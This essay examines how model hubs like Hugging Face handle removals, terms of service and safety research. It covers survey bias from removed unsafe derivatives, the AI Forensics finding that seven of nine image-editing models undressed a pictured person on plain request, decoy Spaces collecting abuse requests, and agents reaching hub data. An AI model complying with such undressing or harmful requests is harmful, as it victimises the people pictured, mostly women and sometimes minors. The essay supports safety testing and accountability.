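Suppose a hub hosts 1,000 derivatives of one popular model and removes 300 of them after complaints about safety. Of the 300 removed, 80 per cent would have complied with a standard set of harmful requests, compared with 20 per cent of the 700 that remain.

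| | Models | Models that comply | Share that comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed | 300 | 240 | 80% |
| Still on the hub | 700 | 140 | 20% |
| All that people uploaded | 1,000 | 380 | 38% |

A researcher who tests the 700 models left on the hub after the removals finds that 20 per cent comply. This is accurate for what a visitor can download that day, but it is far below the true figure of 38 per cent for how often people who alter this model make it unsafe.

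The error can be mistaken for an improvement. If another team had surveyed all 1,000 models a year earlier, readers would see the share fall from 38 to 20 per cent and might conclude that developers had become more careful, even though nobody had changed any of the models.

The size of the error depends on how many models the hub removed and how different they were from the rest. Let *r* be the share it removed, *a* the share of removed models that comply, and *b* the share of remaining models that comply. The survey measures *b*, but the true figure is *ra* + (1 − *r*)*b*, so the survey's figure is too low by *r*(*a* − *b*). Here that is 0.3 × (0.8 − 0.2), or 18 percentage points. If the hub had removed models for reasons unrelated to safety, such as copyright complaints, *a* and *b* might be about equal and the error would be small.

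If the researcher knows that 300 models are missing, she can calculate a range for the true figure. It runs from 14 per cent (140 in 1,000) if none of the missing models complied to 44 per cent (440 in 1,000) if all of them did. That range is too wide to settle much, but reporting it is more honest than reporting 20 per cent alone.

She could narrow the range a lot by testing some of the missing models. Suppose she gets a random sample of 50 of the 300, and 40 of them comply. Allowing for chance, the share among all 300 is probably between 69 and 91 per cent, which puts the original figure between about 35 and 41 per cent. So an accurate survey wouldn't require the hub to keep every model it removes.

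People may also upload removed models again. If 100 of the removed models come back under names like those of the Civitai copies, a search for derivatives of the original will probably miss them. The survey would then undercount even the models that visitors can download.

### What a hub could keep

The easiest record for a hub to keep would be a public entry for each model it removes. The entry could give the dates of upload and removal, the number of downloads, the original model and the reason for the removal. In the invented example, the researcher would learn from these entries that 300 models were missing and that the hub had removed them for safety reasons, so she would know in which direction her survey was likely to be wrong.

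Some of this information may already be in a public database run by the European Commission, because the Digital Services Act requires all but small platforms to submit their reasons for removals to it. Those records omit personal data and were not designed for model testers, so a researcher might not be able to match a record to a particular repository.

A hub could also keep the hash of each removed file. The Zurich researchers' data shows that this can be useful but also dangerous, since the people who had copied the Civitai models used hashes to help others find them. To limit the danger, the hub could keep the list private and let people check one hash at a time. A tester who already has a file could then learn that the hub had removed it, but nobody could use the service as a catalogue.

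To let researchers test a model it has removed, a hub would have to keep copies of the files and give vetted researchers access, because no one can test a model from an entry or a hash alone. The hub could run the researchers' tests on its own machines and return only the results, without sharing the weights.

The strongest objection to keeping removed models for research comes from people harmed by some of the models. A woman whose face someone has used in a pornographic model wants the hub to delete it, and she has little reason to accept that strangers may keep using it. Some files may be illegal to keep. A store of the most dangerous models would also attract thieves, and AI agents reached some of Hugging Face's internal data in July 2026.

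A hub that vets researchers itself could also turn away those who want to study its mistakes. The Digital Services Act addresses this problem for the largest platforms by having a public authority vet researchers who want access to data. But that rule applies only to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and Hugging Face reports far fewer than that worldwide.

These objections are much stronger for some models than for others. A hub could delete illegal files and models of real people, keeping only an entry without the person's name. It could still store a random sample of the abliterated language models it removes. A university or public body could hold the sample and decide who may test it. The owners of the original models might object, and somebody would have to pay for secure storage, but 50 models chosen at random would be enough to correct the survey in the example.

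## How to judge a platform's terms

Researchers, funders and regulators can use the same eight questions to judge a hub's terms. A researcher may choose a hub because it has the model she wants, but if she reads the terms before she starts, she can tell which parts of her study the hub could stop. A funder can find out whether a three-year project might lose its material in the second year, and a regulator can see how the hub treats people who criticise it.

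1. Does the hub explicitly allow people to test what it hosts? Silence is usually enough for someone who downloads a model, but a university's lawyer will want a sentence to point to.
2. May testers publish what they find, including results that embarrass the hub or a developer?
3. Does the content policy make an exception for research, and what does a researcher have to do to qualify?
4. Does the hub tell uploaders when it removes something, and give a reason?
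5. Can an uploader appeal, and is there a deadline for the answer?
6. What is left after a removal: a public entry, the file hashes, or the files themselves?
7. Do the same rules apply to models that the hub's owner made?
8. How do users learn that the terms have changed, and how long do they have before the change takes effect?

The table applies these questions to Hugging Face's terms and to GitHub's rule on dual-use content, the part of GitHub's terms that matters most to testers.

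| Question | Hugging Face | GitHub |
|---|---|---|
| Permission to test | No ban, and the terms describe the hub as a place to "benchmark" models, but they don't promise to protect testers | Explicit permission to post security research, though not to support unlawful attacks |
| Freedom to publish | No ban on publishing results; prompts and models posted as evidence must follow the content policy | Covers ways of exploiting flaws as well as descriptions of them |
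| Research exception | None in the clause on malicious code | Yes, and GitHub assumes that people who post such material mean well; npm is outside the rule |
| Notice and reasons | Hugging Face may remove anything that gives it "a concern" and close accounts without notice; EU law gives users there a right to reasons | GitHub tries to contact the owner first |
| Appeal | By email, with no deadline; EU users can also go to an outside body whose decisions aren't binding | Yes |
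| Records | Copyright notices are public; no promise to keep removed files | Restricted material usually stays online for people who log in |
| Owner's own models | No promise of equal treatment in the terms of service | No special promise, although the removal of an attack on a Microsoft product led to the rule |
| Notice of changes | Ten days after posting on the site | GitHub asked for public comments before it adopted the rule |

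GitHub does better on nearly every line, although Hugging Face couldn't copy its rule unchanged.

Two other hubs show why the question about the owner matters. Google owns Kaggle and makes the Gemma models, and Alibaba runs ModelScope and makes the Qwen models. A tester who publishes a serious flaw in Gemma on Kaggle, or in Qwen on ModelScope, depends on the company she is criticising to keep her work online. On Kaggle, the answers to the first two questions can also vary from page to page. OpenAI's 2025 contest there required entrants to publish the flaws they found, but its rules applied only to one model and only during that contest.

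Which answers matter most depends on the study. Someone who downloads a single model and tests it at home can largely ignore the content policy and the appeals procedure. A team that uploads altered models for others to check depends heavily on both. A regulator will care more about equal treatment and reasons for removal, because those affect everyone who uses the hub.

It also helps to ask what a user can do if the hub breaks a promise. Hugging Face generally limits its liability to what the user paid in the previous 12 months, or $50 for a free service, with exceptions for fraud and gross negligence. Users must file any lawsuit in New York City within a year. A researcher who lost two years of work through a careless removal would probably get more by emailing the company politely than by suing.

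### What AI Forensics found on Hugging Face

A strict rule can look good in a table even if the hub rarely enforces it. Hugging Face bans sexual content made without consent. *Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, July 2026), a study for AI Forensics, examined how easily people could use the hub's Spaces to make such content anyway. Senator Hassan's letter to the company drew on press coverage of the study.

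On 25 June 2026 the researchers first collected the most-liked Spaces for 14 kinds of generative task, up to 100 for each, and had a language model, GLM-5.2, read the code of those that produce images or video. Only 3 per cent contained a check on the output, typically a ready-made function that flags explicit images. None checked the prompt or the uploaded picture. This method can't detect a filter that runs elsewhere, such as in an external service that the Space calls, so the figure covers only checks that developers had added to the Spaces themselves.

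The researchers then tested nine models that powered the highest-ranked image-editing Spaces. They gave each model an AI-generated picture of a person and asked in plain words, without any tricks to get past refusals, for the same picture topless. Seven complied. If the nine had been a random sample, the true share of models that comply could be anywhere from 40 to 97 per cent. The nine instead came from the top of the ranking, where a visitor is likely to look first.

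To learn what people ask for, Bouchaud and Semenzin set up decoy image-editing Spaces that recorded each request and returned an error message instead of a picture. In a week they collected 1,081 different submissions in 33 languages. An AI model sorted these, and the researchers checked a sample by hand but give no error rate. They classed 73 per cent, about 790 requests, as sexual. Of those, 83 per cent sought to undress or sexualise a person in the uploaded picture, nearly always a woman, and 6.7 per cent, about 53, concerned a minor. Only 3.6 per cent of all requests involved recognisable people, so most of the targets were not celebrities. The researchers couldn't tell how many of the people pictured were real.

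The fact that the researchers hadn't advertised the Spaces as sexual doesn't make 73 per cent a lower bound, as they claim, because repeated attempts could have inflated the figure. Every request failed, so anyone who badly wanted a picture had a reason to reword the request and try again, and the researchers removed only duplicates. Suppose 30 per cent of visitors wanted sexual images and each tried six wordings, while everyone else tried once. Sexual requests would then make up 72 per cent of the total (1.8 out of every 2.5). The researchers can't rule this out because they recorded no accounts or addresses. The study is much better evidence that people regularly try to abuse these tools than of what share of users do so. About 53 of the requests were about minors, which is alarming whatever the share.

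In August, AI Forensics described a prototype that automatically tests Spaces and identifies those that can undress people in images (*Unmoderated by Design*, 2026). Hugging Face could run something similar, but if seven of nine leading image-editing models comply with a request to undress someone, the detector will flag many ordinary image editors. Requiring those Spaces to check their output would be more sensible than removing them.

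Journalists have found a similar gap between rules and practice. Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* describes one user with more than a dozen tools for making fake nudes of people in and around politics. The file names alone showed that the tools were meant for a model known for pornography. Hugging Face had removed some similar tools after press reports the year before, but most of the accounts that had posted them still seemed to be open. When Transformer first asked in 2025, the company said its staff were always looking for such content and invited people to report it. It did not answer a follow-up question about whether it was acting proactively.

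A researcher shouldn't assume that Hugging Face enforces its terms evenly. It may remove her carefully labelled test model after a complaint, but leave up a file that breaks the rules far more seriously because nobody has reported it.

### Whether the rules allowed the decoys

AI Forensics may have broken Hugging Face's rules itself, because its decoys looked like working image editors but could never produce an image. Under the terms of service, content "must not be misleading". The content policy also bans "intentionally deceptive Content", which 404 Media quotes with examples including phishing, scams and "inauthentic behavior".

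On a plain reading, the decoys probably breached Hugging Face's terms, and neither rule, as quoted, makes an exception for research. AI Forensics could reply that phishing and scams are meant to harm the people they deceive, whereas its Spaces harmed nobody and told visitors not to submit personal information or pictures they had no right to use. It also generated no images and gave Hugging Face its findings before publishing them. These are good reasons for the company to tolerate the study, even though they don't change the wording of the rules.

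Permission from the hub would still have left privacy and legal problems. The people in the uploaded photographs had no say in whether a research group received the images, and EU data-protection law treats a photograph of an identifiable person as personal data. A decoy can also receive images that are illegal to possess, so anyone planning one needs legal advice and a procedure for handling such files before launching it.

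If researchers have to ask a hub before measuring its moderation, staff may clean up the pages most likely to appear in the study. A research exception could instead require researchers to register their plan with an ethics committee or a regulator, and to tell the hub once they have collected the data. They could also publish a hash of the plan at the start, so that readers could later check that they hadn't changed it.

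### Why the EU's data-access right doesn't help

Bouchaud and Semenzin built the decoys because no collection of real users' prompts existed. Hugging Face may already hold some of these prompts, and the EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers a right to request this general kind of data from certain platforms.

The right covers two kinds of data. Researchers can ask for quick access to data that is already public on the platform, which is useful for large surveys. A national authority must vet them before they can get data that isn't public. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose who funds them, keep the data secure and publish their results free of charge. The research must help people understand "systemic risks", meaning dangers to society at large, such as the spread of illegal content.

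The data-access right in the EU's Digital Services Act applies only to very large platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of its population. Lawmakers reasoned that a service of that size can affect society as a whole and has the resources for heavier duties. The Act requires these companies to assess the systemic risks they create, and the data-access right lets outsiders check those assessments. Smaller platforms don't have to produce assessments for outsiders to check.

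This makes sense for social networks, where the people affected are mostly the people who visit. It fits model hubs less well, because one developer can download a model and put it into an app with millions of users. Those people probably don't count as users of the hub, even though they depend on a model it hosts.

Hugging Face could eventually reach the threshold. According to The Indian Express (2026), the company wants to grow from 18 million users to 100 million, and it would qualify if 45 million of those were in the EU and active each month. The Act also counts visitors without accounts, so a company's number of registered users can't be compared directly with the threshold. If Hugging Face qualified, researchers could ask for data such as removal records or search rankings, but it is unclear whether that right would cover the weights of a removed model.

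### Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face

Nvidia, which has hundreds of its own models on the Hugging Face hub, may soon own the platform. On 3 September 2026 it announced that it had agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, promised that the hub would stay open to models "from every model builder", that developers could choose their own chips, cloud companies and inference providers, and that nobody would have to use Nvidia hardware.

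These promises mainly address the concerns of Nvidia's competitors. They don't cover who will decide on removals, how Nvidia's own models will rank in searches and trending lists, or what outside testers may do. The announcement mentions "safety" and "model evaluation" only as things that Nvidia's resources could help improve. Hugging Face could also host every company's models without treating them equally, because its content policy already lists "Unranking the Content" among the measures it can take, and this removes a model from the rankings while leaving it hosted.

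Nvidia says it is the largest contributor of open models to the hub, with more than 500. Suppose a tester fine-tunes one of these models to see whether it still refuses the requests it refused before. Once the deal closes, Nvidia would own the hub that hosts the model and would also have written its licence. If she used Nvidia's trial service, Nvidia would be her inference provider too, and would control every one of the four layers of rules that apply to the test except the law.

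Nvidia might not use this power against critics. It sells chips to people who run all kinds of models, so it has a commercial reason to host as many as possible, and testers may find that it removes too little. Without published figures, outsiders would struggle to detect bias in either direction. The hub could start by reporting, separately for Nvidia's models and everyone else's, how many complaints it received, how quickly it answered them and how many led to a removal. Even then, a few hundred Nvidia models may attract too few serious complaints for a reliable comparison.

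Users couldn't veto the change, because Hugging Face may transfer its rights and duties under the terms to a successor without asking them, and it can post new terms with ten days' notice. Huang made his promises in a blog post, not in users' contracts. Such promises also depend a good deal on who is in charge. Huang resigned on 12 November over an unrelated controversy, and the board reinstated him on 23 November, according to IndustryWeek's *Nvidia Reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*. Between those dates, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, wrote that his company would "keep fighting for open-source AI" but gave no news of the deal (Mint's *What would Jensen Huang’s Nvidia exit mean for open-source AI* (2026)).

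Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face has not closed, and Nvidia expects to complete it in the first half of 2027. The US Justice Department has asked whether the deal would let Nvidia capture a fundamental distribution point for AI, according to unnamed sources in NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*. The Straits Times' *What are the various US federal and state probes faced by Nvidia*, published after Huang's return, still listed the review. Such inquiries don't always lead to a lawsuit.

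Competition authorities sometimes approve a merger on conditions, which bind a company far more firmly than a blog post does. But the department's questions concern competition, and testers don't compete with Nvidia. Conditions that protect rival chipmakers and model builders might not help someone who wants to publish a flaw in an Nvidia model. Researchers who want a condition that protects them would need to ask for it before the deal closes.

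### Whether the terms matter much

One can reasonably argue that this attention to terms is misplaced, because a hub can't recall a file that people have downloaded. Another uploader reposted Stable Diffusion 1.5 after Runway withdrew it, and thousands of the models that Civitai deleted reappeared on Hugging Face. Many Chinese developers also publish on ModelScope. If one hub adopts hostile terms, uploaders can move, and a tester who recorded the hashes can recognise the same files elsewhere. Model licences and the law apply to her on every hub.

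Researchers can't easily use a model they can't find, even if it is available somewhere. The Civitai copies, for example, had names that hid whom they imitated. Most researchers start with a hub's search box. Trending lists also affect which models people find, as the fake OpenAI repository showed when it reached the top of one. A hub can therefore change which models people study by changing its ranking, without removing any models.

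Rival hosts also have to pay for storage and delivery. Storage is fairly cheap. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about a terabyte at 8-bit precision, which would cost about $20 a month to store at an assumed monthly price of 2 cents per gigabyte. Delivery costs much more. If each of the 2.36 million downloads of the Stable Diffusion copy was 4 gigabytes, the total was about 9.4 million gigabytes, which would have cost roughly $94,000 to deliver even at an assumed 1 cent per gigabyte. A volunteer can easily preserve a popular model but would struggle to distribute it to the public without a large host.

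An unclear clause can also prevent research even if the platform never enforces it, because a university's lawyer may stop the project.

A shared repository also lets scientists compare their results directly, because they can all test the same model at the same commit. If the repository disappears, only the groups that recorded the file hashes can show that they are still testing the same files.

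How much a hub's terms matter depends mostly on the kind of study. They hardly matter to someone who has already saved one model and its licence. They matter a great deal to anyone who surveys thousands of models, shares altered ones, or studies how visitors use the site, because a private copy can't replace the hub for that work. AI Forensics could have tested the nine image models on its own computers, but it could learn what people ask for only from Hugging Face's visitors.

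### A research exception and the people who would abuse it

Hugging Face could improve its content policy by adding an exception for research, but anyone can claim to be a researcher. For example, the person who advertised a GLM-5.3 model for "offensive cyber" could have written "for research purposes only" on the same page.

Identity checks may still let in more impostors than researchers, because researchers may be a small minority of those who apply. Suppose 1,000 people ask to use the exception and 50 of them are researchers. If the reviewers approve 90 per cent of the researchers and wrongly approve 10 per cent of the others, they let in 45 researchers and 95 impostors, so about two-thirds of the approved group are impostors. If the reviewers wrongly approve only 1 per cent of the others, that share falls to roughly a sixth. But checks that strict take time and tend to favour people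 with a university address, and they might have excluded the student who exposed GPT-4chan with four tweets.

A hub could avoid much of this by basing the exception on what people do rather than who they are. It could allow a dangerous test model if the uploader gates it with manual approval of each request, describes the planted or altered behaviour at the top of the model card, avoids names that resemble anyone else's, and sets a date for taking it down. A genuine researcher could meet these conditions in an afternoon, and an impostor who met them all would do much less harm than one who posted the same model openly. Manual approval would still let uploaders turn away critics, so the hub should require them to explain refusals.

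Any exception for researchers should exclude some material, such as illegal images and pornographic models of real people. ConductAtlas' *Restricted Content Categories Including Minor Safety and Privacy* notes that the policy also covers private information revealed without permission. There is little reason to relax that rule for researchers who can remove the names.

Decoys need different conditions because gating would defeat their purpose. A hub could permit them for a fixed period if they produce nothing harmful, collect no more data than the study needs, and have approval from an ethics committee. AI Forensics says it met the first two conditions. Ethics approval matters because a data thief could otherwise set up an identical page and claim it was a study.

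### Vetting, archives and mirrors

A research exception doesn't restore a model that has already been taken down. Vetting, archives and mirrors can each help with that problem, but their drawbacks differ greatly.

The cheapest option is an archive of documents. ConductAtlas stores dated copies of Hugging Face's terms and content policy with a hash of each text, and says it checks daily where it can. This partly makes up for a hub changing its terms without writing to its users. ConductAtlas labels its summaries as machine-written and unread by any person, so a tester should rely on the quoted clauses and save her own copy of the page. An archive could also hold model cards and file hashes. It would take up little space and contain nothing an attacker could run, although a list of hashes for models of real people would need to stay private.

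A mirror is a copy of a hub's repositories, run by somebody else. It lets studies continue when the hub closes an account by mistake, changes hands or goes offline. A mirror that automatically copies every removal loses the same models as the hub, but one that copies none becomes the place to find fake pornography of real people. A reasonable compromise is to close public access whenever the hub does, delete illegal files and models of real people, and keep the other removed files in sealed storage. The operator must also respect licences that forbid sharing, so a lawful mirror cannot include every repository.

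Vetting is most useful for deciding who may open that storage. It is slow, and a panel of established academics may turn away outsiders with good ideas. Those drawbacks are worth accepting for files that could do serious harm, provided that neither the hub nor the model's developer sits on the panel. Ordinary models don't justify them, since anyone could download the files before the removal and many people probably did.

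Somebody has to pay for sealed storage and the staff to run it. Nvidia could easily afford to, but it would be funding a body that preserves criticism of its own models, so it would need to give the money without gaining control over admissions. Funders can already require the researchers they support to record hashes, save the licence, and deposit a copy of each tested model with a university library whenever the licence allows it.
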